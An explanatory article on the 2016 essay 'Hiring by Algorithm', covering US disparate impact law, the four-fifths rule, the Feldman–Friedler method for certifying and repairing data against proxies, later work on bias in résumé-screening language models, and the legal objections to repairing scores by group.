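# "Hiring by Algorithm" (2016): Ifeoma Ajunwa's work with computer scientists on disparate impact

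## The 2016 essay and the law it addresses

*Hiring by Algorithm* (2016) is an essay by the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa and the computer scientists Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian. It is about disparate impact, the American legal term for a neutral-looking selection practice that screens out one protected group much more than another, whatever the employer intended. Ajunwa and her co-authors were concerned with employers who let software sort job applicants. They argued that an employer's data can carry hidden information about race or sex, that a statistical procedure can remove this information before any algorithm learns from the data, and that the law should require employers to use this procedure. They posted the essay on SSRN, a repository of working papers, on 10 March.

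Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian had already published the procedure in 2015, in a technical paper with John Moeller and an undergraduate, Michael Feldman. Friedler's curriculum vitae (2025) calls the essay a "translation" of that paper for a legal audience. Friedler taught at Haverford College in Pennsylvania, and the method grew out of work with colleagues at the universities of Utah and Arizona, according to the college's *Sorelle Friedler Studies Programming and Prejudice*. In 2015–16 Friedler also held a fellowship at Data & Society, a New York research institute, for a project on taking the prevention of discrimination in machine learning "from theory to law and policy".

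Ajunwa, an affiliate of the same institute, contributed the legal expertise. According to Ajunwa's curriculum vitae (2021), Ajunwa was then an assistant professor at the University of the District of Columbia's law school, had earlier spent two years in private practice, and finished a sociology doctorate at Columbia in 2017.

The essay was presented on 2 April 2016 at "Unlocking the Black Box", a two-day conference of Yale Law School's Information Society Project. In their *Call for Abstracts*, the organisers had named three problems with algorithmic decisions: the data may be inaccurate or inappropriate, the modelling may be biased, and outsiders often cannot see how the results are used. One organiser, the law professor Frank Pasquale, wanted professionals to be involved. He wrote in *The Emerging Law of Algorithms, Robots, and Predictive Analytics* that such systems "need professional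 guidance as much as professionals need these systems". The essay suited that agenda well because it proposed putting lawyers and software engineers on the same certifying team.

"Hiring by Algorithm" seems never to have been published in a journal. Friedler lists it under workshop papers and technical reports, and Ajunwa's 2021 list of publications does not include it. Its SSRN number now leads to a later article by Ajunwa, and the full text is hard to find. The account of its claims below is therefore based on the abstract, which a Data & Society library record preserved in March 2016.

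### Title VII and its two kinds of discrimination

The essay addresses Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers, employment agencies and labour unions to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Such traits are called protected attributes. The act also created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, though Congress gave it real enforcement powers only in 1972.

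Most people think of discrimination as what lawyers call disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. Employers rarely admit to this, so courts let plaintiffs prove it with circumstantial evidence. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes the usual sequence. A rejected applicant first shows that she belongs to a protected class and was qualified, and that the job stayed open or went to someone outside the class. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for the rejection, which the applicant must prove is a pretext.

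Hiring software fits this pattern poorly because few developers set out to build a tool that rejects women. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) adds that unequal treatment can be hard to prove because companies often keep their data and models secret, or the models are too complex to read, so an applicant may have no way to discover that the software treated her differently.

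Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employment practice can be unlawful even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The doctrine comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Before Title VII, Black employees at Duke Power's plant in North Carolina could work only in the labour department, which paid the least. The company required a high school diploma for the better departments, and on the day Title VII took effect it added aptitude tests. Both requirements applied to everyone, but the Court noted that 34% of white men in the state had completed high school, compared with 12% of Black men, according to the 1960 census. It traced the gap in test scores to unequal schooling. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it had never shown that a diploma or a test score was related to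 doing the jobs well. White employees who had joined before the requirements, and who met neither, were performing adequately.

Lawyers explain the purpose of the doctrine in two ways. One is that it catches concealed intent, since effects are easier to observe than motives. The timing of Duke Power's tests, for example, was suspicious. The other is that it promotes fair distribution. If past injustice explains why one group does worse on a test, an employer should not be free to carry that injustice forward with a test the job does not need. According to the textbook chapter, the law contains elements of both, and the distributive side has weakened over the years. The choice between them matters a good deal for hiring software, because an algorithm can pick up a bias from old records without any hidden intent to discriminate.

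Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A case now runs in three steps:

1. The plaintiff makes a statistical showing that a particular practice selects one group at a markedly lower rate than another.
2. The employer may answer with business necessity, the defence that the practice is job-related and needed. For a screening test or an algorithm this usually means evidence of validity, that is, evidence that the scores predict some quality the job calls for.
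3. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative: another practice that meets the employer's need with less disparate impact.

Scholars disagree about how well these steps suit algorithms. Many legal scholars, including Ajunwa, have argued that opaque software and trade secrecy obstruct plaintiffs. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, take the opposite view, at least for disparities that run in one direction. They argue that a human recruiter's standards drift between interviews, while an algorithm applies the same criteria to every applicant and so produces a much cleaner statistic for the plaintiff's opening showing. Both points can be true, because plaintiffs can use that statistic only if they can get the data.

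### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule is the usual test of whether a gap between groups' selection rates is large enough to count. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and other federal agencies issued in 1978. Under the rule, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact.

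Suppose 250 men and 150 women apply for a job, and a screening program sends 100 of the men and 42 of the women on to interview. The selection rate is 100/250, or 40%, for men and 42/150, or 28%, for women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 28/40 = 0.70, which is under 0.80, so the program fails the test. To pass, it would have to select at least 32% of the women, or 48 instead of 42.

The rule is rough. If ten men and ten women apply, and five men and three women are selected, the ratio is 0.60, and selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.80. The guidelines therefore let the agencies discount a gap based on very small numbers, and act on a smaller gap when the statistics are strong. An employer that fails the test can still argue business necessity. The guidelines do not bind judges, but courts have tended to defer to them, and employers rely on them widely.

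On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on questions of law, issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the office would limit liability to practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". It would also let an employer establish business necessity by showing only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for some valid purpose. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines for review.

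Neither move repeals the statute. In September, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argued in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that Title VII's disparate impact provisions still protect qualified workers from unfair screening by AI. But the Office of Legal Counsel has in effect adopted the concealed-intent account of the doctrine and dropped the other. If courts followed that view, the law would largely not cover the situation that most concerned Ajunwa and the computer scientists, in which software disadvantages a group without anyone meaning it to.

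### Why deleting the race or sex column does not help

An employer worried about discrimination might withhold protected attributes from the software, as companies that sell hiring assessments commonly do. Brookings researchers found that these companies typically avoid claims of disparate treatment this way. The practice gives little protection against disparate impact, because permitted data, such as a postcode, can act as a proxy that reveals a protected attribute.

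A hypothetical employer receives 100 applications from each of two postcodes. In the northern one, 90 applicants are white and 10 are Black; in the southern one, 10 are white and 90 are Black. The employer's past hires came mostly from the north, and an algorithm trained on those records passes half of the northern applicants and a fifth of the southern ones, based only on postcode. It passes 47 of the 100 white applicants (45 from the north and 2 from the south) and 23 of the 100 Black applicants (5 from the north and 18 from the south). The ratio is 23/47, or 0.49, far below four-fifths, even though the algorithm had no race column and passed Black and white applicants at the same rate within each postcode.

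Amazon had a similar problem with sex bias. *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* (Ajunwa 2020) recounts from press reports that the company's engineers in Edinburgh built 500 computer models to search past candidates' résumés for some 50,000 key terms. Most of those résumés came from men. The system learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's" and to filter out graduates of two women-only colleges. Within a year the engineers noticed that it favoured men, and Amazon later abandoned it.

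One could also delete the postcode, the word "women's" and the names of the colleges. But items that each reveal little about an applicant's race or sex, such as a school, a commuting distance and a gap in employment, may reveal a lot when combined. An employer who removed everything with some connection to a protected attribute might have very little left to judge applicants on.

Bias can come from the training data as well as from proxies. An article in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main American computing society, gives the examples of data that include few women and data with job ratings written by a biased supervisor. An algorithm that learns from such data may systematically downgrade female applicants even when it is not given their sex. Deleting data on race and sex also makes the problem harder to detect, because an employer needs those records to calculate the selection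 rates that would reveal it.

### The essay's claims

"Hiring by Algorithm" begins with proxies, data that look neutral but from which an algorithm can predict protected attributes with high accuracy. Ajunwa and her colleagues argue that the algorithm can then use that information in its decisions and cause a disparate impact, even though companies had adopted algorithmic decision-making on the presumption that it was efficient and impartial. Accurate prediction shows that the information is available to an algorithm, but not whether a given algorithm uses it.

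As a remedy, "Hiring by Algorithm" describes a way to repair the data by changing the permitted attributes so that they no longer reveal the protected one. It argues that any algorithm trained on the repaired data would make non-discriminatory decisions. Because the repair happens before the employer judges any individual, no decision has to be reversed afterwards.

The essay then makes a legal argument that such repair should be mandatory as a measure against discrimination. A short summary on Data & Society's web page *Carlos E Scheidegger* describes the argument as based on "well settled legal doctrines" against race and sex discrimination in hiring.

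"Hiring by Algorithm" draws its certification proposal from the Fair Employment Mark, a seal that the law professors Ian Ayres and Jennifer Gerarda Brown had devised for employers who pledge not to discriminate by sexual orientation. Teams of lawyers, working with software engineers and data scientists, would certify that an employer had repaired its data.

The last claim addresses the employer's best reply, that repairing the data makes decisions less accurate and business necessity therefore excuses using unrepaired data. Ajunwa and her co-authors concede that they found evidence of this trade-off. But on one data set, where past decisions had failed the four-fifths rule, they could repair the data so that any algorithm later trained on it would be non-discriminatory, with essentially the same accuracy. A plaintiff could use such a result to rebut the defence, by showing that an algorithm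 trained on repaired data still makes decisions consistent with the earlier ones. However, the result comes from a single data set, and "accuracy" here appears to mean agreement with past decisions that themselves had a disparate impact.

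## How the method detects and repairs disparate impact

The procedure that "Hiring by Algorithm" proposes the law require has two parts, a test for hidden group information and a repair that removes it. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) worked out both in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, and published the final version at a data-mining conference in 2015. They imagine an auditor who cannot see an employer's algorithm, perhaps because it is a trade secret, but can see the data the algorithm uses. The auditor assumes that the employer is not secretly feeding race or sex to the software. The idea behind the test is that an algorithm cannot favour one group if nothing in its data distinguishes the groups.

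### Detection

The auditor trains a program to predict each applicant's protected attribute from all the other data. If the predictions are accurate, the data contain proxies for that attribute.

Feldman and colleagues measure how well a program predicts a person's group by its balanced error rate, the average of its error rates on the two groups. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because if 90 of 100 applicants are men, a program that always answers "man" is right 90% of the time even though it can't tell men from women. Its balanced error rate is 1/2, because it is wrong about none of the men and all of the women. A rate of 1/2 is no better than guessing, and a rate of 0 means the program can identify everyone's group from the data. In the earlier example of the two postcodes, a program that guesses "white" for the north and "Black" for the south is wrong about 10% of each group, so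 its balanced error rate is 0.10.

The auditor also needs to know how low the error must be before it matters legally. Feldman and colleagues derive a threshold from the four-fifths rule by treating the hiring decision itself as a guess about group membership. Suppose someone guesses that every selected applicant belongs to the majority and every rejected applicant to the minority. Let β be the minority's selection rate and m the majority's. The guess is wrong about the minority applicants who were selected, a share β of their group, and about the majority applicants who were rejected, a share 1 − m of theirs. So

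balanced error rate = (β + 1 − m) / 2.

Under the four-fifths rule there is disparate impact when β/m is 0.8 or less, which is the same as saying that m is at least 1.25β. Putting 1.25β in place of m gives

balanced error rate ≤ (1 + β − 1.25β) / 2 = 1/2 − β/8.

Any selection rule with a disparate impact also predicts group membership, with an error of at most 1/2 − β/8. If the best predictor has a higher error than that, no such rule can exist at that selection rate, and the auditor can certify the data. Conversely, anyone who can predict the group that well could create a disparate impact by hiring the people whom the predictor labels as majority.

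Suppose an employer selects 30% of minority applicants and 50% of majority applicants. The ratio is 0.6, which fails the four-fifths rule. The balanced error rate of the hiring decision, read as a guess about group, is (0.30 + 0.50)/2 = 0.40, and the threshold is 0.5 − 0.30/8 = 0.4625. The error is below the threshold, as the theorem requires. (One sentence in the paper's account of its experiments has the direction backwards, and states that any classifier will have disparate impact above the threshold. The proof has it the right way round.)

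If the data passes the test, no algorithm the employer trains on it will have a disparate impact at the given selection rate, but a failure does not show that the employer's own algorithm has one.

Whether the data passes also depends on how good the auditor's predictor is, since a weak one may miss a proxy that the employer's software later finds. Feldman and colleagues used a support vector machine, a standard algorithm that looks for a boundary between two groups, and weighted it so that both groups counted equally whatever their size. They saw an advantage in relying on a predictor, because as learning algorithms get better at exploiting subtle proxies, auditors can use the same algorithms to find them.

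### Repair

When data fail the test, the employer can ask for a repaired version. The repair changes one column at a time, such as test scores. It finds each person's rank within their own group, looks up the value at that rank in every group, and replaces the person's value with the median of those values. With two groups, the median is the midpoint between the two values.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented test scores. Women's scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. A man with 500 and a woman with 750 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so they hold the same rank within their groups. (Feldman and colleagues call this the 95th percentile, though it is nearer the 98th.) The repair gives both of them the midpoint of their scores, 625. Afterward, men's and women's scores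 have the same distribution, with a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75, so a score no longer helps to predict a person's sex.

The repair keeps applicants in the same order within each group, so an algorithm can still prefer stronger candidates to weaker ones, but the order across groups changes. A woman who scored 625 ranks lower among women than the man with 500 does among men, so her repaired score is about 531 and his is 625. Whether that is fair depends on why the groups' scores differed, which the method does not establish. Feldman and colleagues compare their approach to a Texas law that admits the top tenth of every high school class to the University of Texas. The law also ranks people within a group, their school, and treats equal ranks alike.

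The repair uses the median distribution because, of all the distributions the groups could share, this one requires the least total movement of scores and so should preserve the most useful information. It does not change the record of past decisions, so an algorithm can still learn which ranks employers favoured, but it can no longer learn to favour a group. The repair program needs the protected attribute, so an employer has to record each applicant's race or sex even though the hiring algorithm never receives it.

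An employer who fears losing too much accuracy can repair the data only partly. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how far each value moves towards its fully repaired version. At λ = 0.5, the man's 500 becomes 562.5 and the woman's 750 becomes 687.5. Feldman and colleagues call this geometric repair. They also describe a combinatorial repair, which moves values by steps in rank and can occasionally reverse the order of two people from the same group.

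### The experiments

Feldman and colleagues tried the method on three data sets:

- 118 results from a firefighters' promotion exam, which had led to the Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The protected attribute was race, and the outcome was whether the candidate scored at least 70%.
- 1,000 German credit records, in which they treated age as protected and split people at 25. The outcome was good or bad credit.
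- 48,842 records of American adults' incomes, known as Adult income. The protected attribute was sex, and the outcome was an income above $50,000.

They made 21 versions of each, the original plus ten degrees of each kind of repair. They then trained three common classifiers (logistic regression, a support vector machine and Gaussian naive Bayes). The detection test worked well. The only data that passed and still showed a disparate impact lay very close to the threshold, probably because of error in estimating β.

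All three data sets failed the four-fifths rule before repair and passed it afterward. To measure how repair affected prediction, Feldman and colleagues defined utility as one minus the balanced error rate in predicting the recorded outcome, so that 50% is chance. With the support vector machine, full repair lowered utility on the Adult income data only from about 74% to 72%. On the German credit data, utility fell from about 72% to 50%, so the repaired data no longer helped to tell good credit from bad. Feldman and colleagues suspected that the credit decisions themselves explained the difference, since other researchers' fairness methods showed a similar decline on the same data.

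The accuracy lost through repair varies greatly, and an employer cannot know how much will be lost without trying it. Some of that loss may be desirable. Feldman and colleagues point out that if past decisions were discriminatory, an algorithm that agrees with those decisions less often may be better.

Two smaller results matter for hiring. Repairing the Adult income data for race and sex together reduced utility about as much as whichever single repair reduced it more, though the data set's size probably helped, because each subgroup was still large. Some partial repairs overcorrected, so the classifier selected a larger share of the minority than of the majority.

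The repair needs values that can be put in order, so Feldman and colleagues dropped every column of unordered categories before running their experiments. The method as they built it can repair test scores and years of experience, but it can only delete unordered categories such as postcodes and college names, which are the proxies that people worry about most in hiring.

### What a certificate can miss

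The theorem uses β, the minority's selection rate, which Feldman and colleagues estimate from the data. If an employer later uses the same data to make a far more selective decision, the certificate does not apply to that decision.

Suppose the best predictor of sex has a balanced error rate of 0.47. The employer selected 30% of women in past decisions, so the threshold is 0.4625 and the data pass. The employer then uses the data to fill a few sought-after posts, selecting 1% of women and 2% of men. The ratio of these rates is 0.5, which fails the four-fifths rule. But this decision has a balanced error rate of (0.01 + 0.98)/2 = 0.495, which is higher than 0.47, so the certificate does not rule it out. At β = 0.01, the correct threshold would have been 0.49875, and the data would have failed.

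Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, made this dependence explicit by restating the theorem with each algorithm's own selection rate in place of a single β. Feldman and colleagues had noticed part of the problem: the bound becomes uninformative as β approaches zero, and a company could lower β by interviewing many minority applicants whom it never means to hire. Where β is uncertain, they advise using the lowest plausible value. For a job with a hundred applicants per opening, this means requiring data that reveal almost nothing about an applicant's group. Full repair of a single column meets that requirement, but partial repair generally does not.

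A second gap appears when the data has several columns. The proof that repair works treats the data as a single column, and Feldman and colleagues extend the method by repairing each column separately. For example, half of each group might score high and half low on each of two tests. In group A, the people who do well on one test also do well on the other, while in group B, those who do well on one do badly on the other. Each test alone has the same distribution in both groups, so the repair changes nothing. But together, the two scores reveal everyone's group, and an employer who hires only people with two high scores will take half of group A and nobody from group B.

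The auditor could catch this by running the detection test again after the repair, but only with a suitable predictor. The linear support vector machine described in the paper only adds up weighted scores, and a high score on either test is equally common in both groups. It would therefore predict group membership no better than chance, and the auditor would certify the data.

### Repairing the columns together

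Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, aim to close the second gap by adjusting the columns one at a time. They rank people within each group on the first column, as before. For the second, they rank each person among people of the same group who also have similar adjusted values in the first column, and they continue this way through the remaining columns. In the example of the two tests, this would spread the second scores of group A's high scorers over the whole range, and the telltale pattern would disappear. Their method also handles categories and counts, by drawing a random rank from the range that people with the same value share.

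In a simulation with 10,000 cases, repairing columns separately left a visible gap between the two groups' predictions, and the chained repair closed it. Johndrow and Lum then applied the method to criminal records from Broward County, Florida, with race as the protected attribute, to predict who would be arrested again within two years. The predictions became nearly identical across races, while the probability that the model ranked a person who was re-arrested above one who was not fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. The method is laborious because each link in the chain needs its own statistical model, and Johndrow and Lum warn against automating the choice. Choosing models by hand is feasible for their six columns but hardly for the thousands of terms in a pile of résumés.

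Del Barrio and colleagues moved all the columns at once. They used optimal transport, a branch of mathematics concerned with the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another, to shift both groups onto a common distribution. They tested it on five numerical columns of Adult income:

| Repair | Ratio, logistic regression | Error, logistic regression | Ratio, random forest | Error, random forest |
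|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 20.6% | 0.48 | 16.8% |
| Each column separately | 0.94 | 21.3% | 1.09 | 21.5% |
| All columns together | 1.00 | 20.8% | 1.00 | 20.5% |

Joint repair did better on both counts. But the random forest, the more flexible of the two algorithms, lost most of its advantage in accuracy.

Del Barrio and colleagues also found a flaw in geometric partial repair. Suppose one group scores between 0 and 10 and the other between 90 and 100. Full repair would move everyone to between 45 and 55. An 80% repair puts the first group between 36 and 46 and the second between 54 and 64, so an employer could still tell from any score which group the person belongs to. They proposed a random repair instead, which gives each person the fully repaired value with probability λ and otherwise leaves the original. This guarantees that the groups overlap by at least λ. With logistic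 regression, random repair reached the four-fifths level at λ = 0.3, while geometric repair needed λ = 0.55 and made slightly more errors. An applicant might reasonably object, though, that chance decided whether the employer saw her original score or her repaired one.

In *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, Agarwal and Deshpande (2022) criticised most successors of the 2015 method for offering weak guarantees or none. They constructed randomised data on which the best classifier is as accurate as any classifier with equal selection rates could be on the original data. Their proof assumes complete knowledge of the population, which no employer has, and in practice the trade-off between accuracy and fairness persists. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) compares current programs for computing the common distribution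 and finds that some give up accuracy for fairness, while those built on neural networks tend to keep accuracy but leave a gap between the groups.

### Résumés read by language models

All of this work concerns tables of data. Many employers now have language models read the résumés themselves, and the method's detection step applies to those models much better than its repair step does.

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, come closest to repeating the 2015 procedure on text. They used 24,000 synthetic applicant profiles with short biographies, and nine models that turn text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a scoring program can read. A classifier predicted gender with 97% to 99.5% accuracy from the original biographies and the applicants' other data. After they removed names,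 pronouns and titles, its accuracy was still 74.5% to 80.2%.

In the 2015 paper's terms, these scrubbed biographies have balanced error rates between about 0.20 and 0.26. The threshold, 1/2 − β/8, is lowest when an employer selects everyone in the minority, and even then it is 0.375, so the data would fail the test at any selection rate.

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys then tried adversarial training, a repair suited to text. They trained one part of a network to score applicants and a second part to predict gender from the first part's internal numbers, and penalised the first part whenever the prediction was correct. This made scores fairer mainly when the biographies still contained names and pronouns, and they concluded that it complements scrubbing but cannot replace it. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues were more optimistic in *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025). They used the same profiles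 and two older language models, and either trained adversarially or deleted words that acted as proxies. They reported that both approaches kept the scoring program from reproducing bias in its training scores. However, the database's creators had added that bias to otherwise neutral scores, and bias in real hiring records may be harder to isolate.

An employer who asks a commercial language model to rank résumés cannot repair the model's training data and can only edit the résumés. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues tested 18 models on 4,100 synthetic résumés without names, written for jobs in Singapore. Applicants for the same job had identical qualifications and differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models favoured résumés with details typical of Chinese and Caucasian men, and asking them to explain their decisions did not reliably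 help.

Tan and colleagues also showed that weak proxies can become strong predictors when combined. On a scale where 1 is perfect, one model's guesses about gender scored 0.47 from languages alone, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. The researchers chose stereotypical details on purpose, so the results show what the models can infer, not how much discrimination occurs in practice.

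Language models can also add proxies to the text they write. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had models write German résumés from identical profiles under male and female names, then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple word-counting classifier still identified the gender of the original name 82.5% of the time for ChatGPT and 87.7% for Gemini. The main clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. The same test found almost no sign of whether the name was German or Turkish.

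None of these four studies repaired text by rank, and it is hard to see how one could, since words have no natural order. The method could still be applied to a language model's output. If the model gives every résumé a score from 1 to 100, an employer could repair that single column of scores exactly as Feldman and colleagues repaired test scores. There would be no other columns to correlate with it, and selection rates would be equal at any cut-off, apart from ties. But the employer would then be openly adjusting each applicant's final score by race or sex, which is much harder to defend in law than repairing the data beforehand.

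## Whether the law would accept repaired data

The strongest legal argument for data repair is its timing. Ajunwa and colleagues pointed out that an employer that repairs its data before using the software to evaluate anyone has no decision to reverse. Lawsuits come after the harm, when a court that finds discrimination may have to disturb jobs or promotions that other people already expect. A duty to test and repair the data would also protect applicants who could never gather the evidence to sue, and the cost would fall on the employer, who holds the data.

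### A mandate and a certificate

The model for certification, the Fair Employment Mark, dates from the mid-2000s, when Title VII did not clearly protect gay employees. Congress had repeatedly failed to pass the Employment Non-Discrimination Act, which would have protected them. Ian Ayres and Jennifer Gerarda Brown turned the bill's text into a private contract. An employer that signed the licence promised to obey the bill's terms and in return could display the mark, the letters FE in a circle. The contract made applicants and employees its beneficiaries, so an applicant whom a licensed employer rejected for being gay could sue for breach of contract.

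Ayres and Brown's licensees made a promise about their conduct, and the people it protected could enforce it. For the certificate in "Hiring by Algorithm", Ajunwa and her co-authors instead wanted lawyers and engineers to inspect and vouch for the data, and they wanted the repair itself to be compulsory. Job seekers could not use a seal that every employer must have to choose between employers, so it would be closer to a vehicle inspection than to the Fair Employment Mark.

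Requiring repair also raises legal problems that a voluntary seal avoids. Congress gave the EEOC power to issue only procedural rules under Title VII, so the agency could recommend repair but would need new legislation to require it. A requirement would also mean the government was ordering employers to process applicants' data by race. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), argued that the Constitution bars the federal government from coercing employers into decisions motivated by race. That objection would not apply to a private seal, though employers who adopted it would still have to obey Title VII.

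### Business necessity

An employer whose software has a disparate impact will usually plead business necessity. Ajunwa and her co-authors answered that if an algorithm trained on repaired data is nearly as accurate, the employer does not need the unrepaired data. Anyone with the data could test this by experiment, which would replace a dispute between experts.

But accuracy here means agreement with past decisions, and if those decisions had a disparate impact, fair ones cannot match them completely. Suppose an employer hired 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. Any set of decisions with equal selection rates must differ from these in at least 20 of the 200 cases, whether it adds 20 women, drops 20 men or does some of each. An algorithm trained on repaired data can still be as accurate as one trained on the original data, because no algorithm copies past decisions perfectly and the new one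 may make different errors rather than more of them.

A court would care more about whether the data identify people who can do the job. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), the law professor Pauline Kim pointed out that a model trained on a biased selection process can be accurate at the task its designers set while reproducing the bias. This weakens both sides' use of the accuracy figures. An employer who shows that repair lowered accuracy has shown only that the software copies old choices less closely. Nor can a plaintiff establish that the repaired data identify good workers just by showing that accuracy held up.

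A better experiment would compare the repaired data with later performance at work, although supervisors' ratings may be biased and nobody rates the applicants whom the employer rejected. None of the three data sets in the 2015 paper recorded job performance. The loss of accuracy from repair ranged from slight on the income data to total on the German credit data. One favourable data set is enough to refute the claim that repair always ruins accuracy, but a plaintiff would need a favourable result on the employer's own data.

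The argument fits better as a claim that the employer had a less discriminatory alternative. Business necessity concerns the practice the employer used, so a test can be job-related even if another would do equally well. The plaintiff can raise the other test at the next step of the case, but then has to prove that it works. The computer scientist Manish Raghavan and Pauline Kim write in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (2024) that very few plaintiffs succeed this way.

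The Office of Legal Counsel's reading would make success even rarer. It requires the alternative to be equally effective, taking cost and other burdens into account, and a plaintiff loses if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable". Even a loss as slight as the one on the income data might then defeat the claim. A weakness of this reading is that it takes its standard partly from *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, which the Supreme Court decided on 5 June 1989. In 1991 Congress told courts to apply the concept of an alternative practice as the law stood on 4 June 1989, the day before that decision.

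### The four-fifths rule in court

The essay's proposed certificate depends on the four-fifths rule, which sets the threshold for the detection test. But Raghavan and Kim stress that the rule has never been the legal definition of discrimination. The agencies adopted it to decide which employers to scrutinize. The Supreme Court observed in 1988 that the rule had given courts no more than a rule of thumb, and appeals courts have declined to treat it as decisive.

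One reason is that the ratio ignores sample size. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, a ratio of 0.67. One firm has 100 applicants of each sex, while the other has ten of each and hires three men and two women.

Courts therefore also ask how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. At the small firm, it would do so more than half the time. At the larger firm, it would do so about one time in ten, which is still above the common 5% cutoff. With 1,000 applicants of each sex and the same rates, chance would almost never produce such a gap. In a very large data set, though, a significance test can flag a gap too small to matter, so courts also consider the gap's size.

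The ratio also depends heavily on how selective the employer is. In Raghavan and Kim's second example, one employer hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.75, so the employer fails, although the rates differ by only half a percentage point. Another employer hires 90% of white applicants and 73% of Black applicants, a gap of 17 points, but passes because its ratio is 0.81.

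An auditor could certify the second employer's data. Using its hiring decisions to guess applicants' race gives a balanced error rate of (0.73 + 0.10)/2 = 0.415. This is above the threshold of 0.5 − 0.73/8, or about 0.409, so the data pass if no better predictor of race exists. Yet with 1,000 applicants of each race, the gap in hiring rates would be far too large to attribute to chance, and a plaintiff could use it to open a case.

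This objection applies more strongly to the certificate than to the repair. An auditor could replace four-fifths with a stricter ratio such as nine-tenths, which would change the threshold to 1/2 − β/18, and the data in this example would fail. Full repair of a single score equalises selection rates at every cutoff. This prevents a trick that worried Raghavan and Kim, in which an employer picks the one cutoff where the rates happen to look equal while the ranking above it still favours one group.

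Their other concern does apply to repair. Psychologists who design hiring tests traditionally look at why groups score differently and weigh that against the test's validity. Software that automatically enforces a ratio skips this step, and developers may aim to pass the statistical test without finding out what was unfair. Repair also skips this step, because it closes a gap between groups whatever the cause.

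### Changing scores by group

A more serious objection is that repair gives people with identical scores different results because of their group. On the 2015 paper's invented test, where women score higher on average, repair raises a man's score of 500 to 625 and lowers a woman's score of 500 to 437.5.

Full repair relies on ranks within each group, and Congress prohibited a very similar practice in 1991. During the 1980s, state employment offices ranked job seekers on a federal aptitude test only against others of the same race, and sent employers the resulting percentiles. Critics called this race-norming. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it unlawful to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cutoffs or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The provision, 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l), has no exception for employers with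 good intentions.

The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had given its firefighters a promotion exam for lieutenant and captain, and white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued, and won by five votes to four. The majority held that an employer may take such a race-based step only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. New Haven lacked that basis because the exam was job-related and nobody had shown an equally valid alternative that the city had refused to adopt.

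The city's defenders had suggested banding, which treats scores within a range as equal. The Court said that adopting it after seeing the results, to make minority candidates' scores look higher, would have violated the ban on adjusting scores. If New Haven had repaired the scores by race before promoting anyone, it would have violated the 1991 provision. A plaintiff also could not easily offer such a repair as a less discriminatory alternative, since a court is unlikely to fault an employer for refusing to break the law.

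The best reply also comes from *Ricci*, where Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity regardless of race. An employer that repairs its data in advance could claim to be doing just that.

But the employer must also repair each new applicant's data. Suppose software trained on the repaired scores above learns to pass anyone with at least 550, about 16% of each sex. If the employer gives it unrepaired scores, the software will pass half of the women and about one man in 740. To avoid this, the employer has to look up each applicant's sex and change the score accordingly. The employer is then adjusting individual results by sex, even though it does not have to reverse any decision.

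One could argue that the ban covers only tests, a word the statute does not define. A score from an online assessment is surely a test result, while years of experience listed on a résumé may not be. But an employer that avoids the ban in this way still has to answer a claim of disparate treatment.

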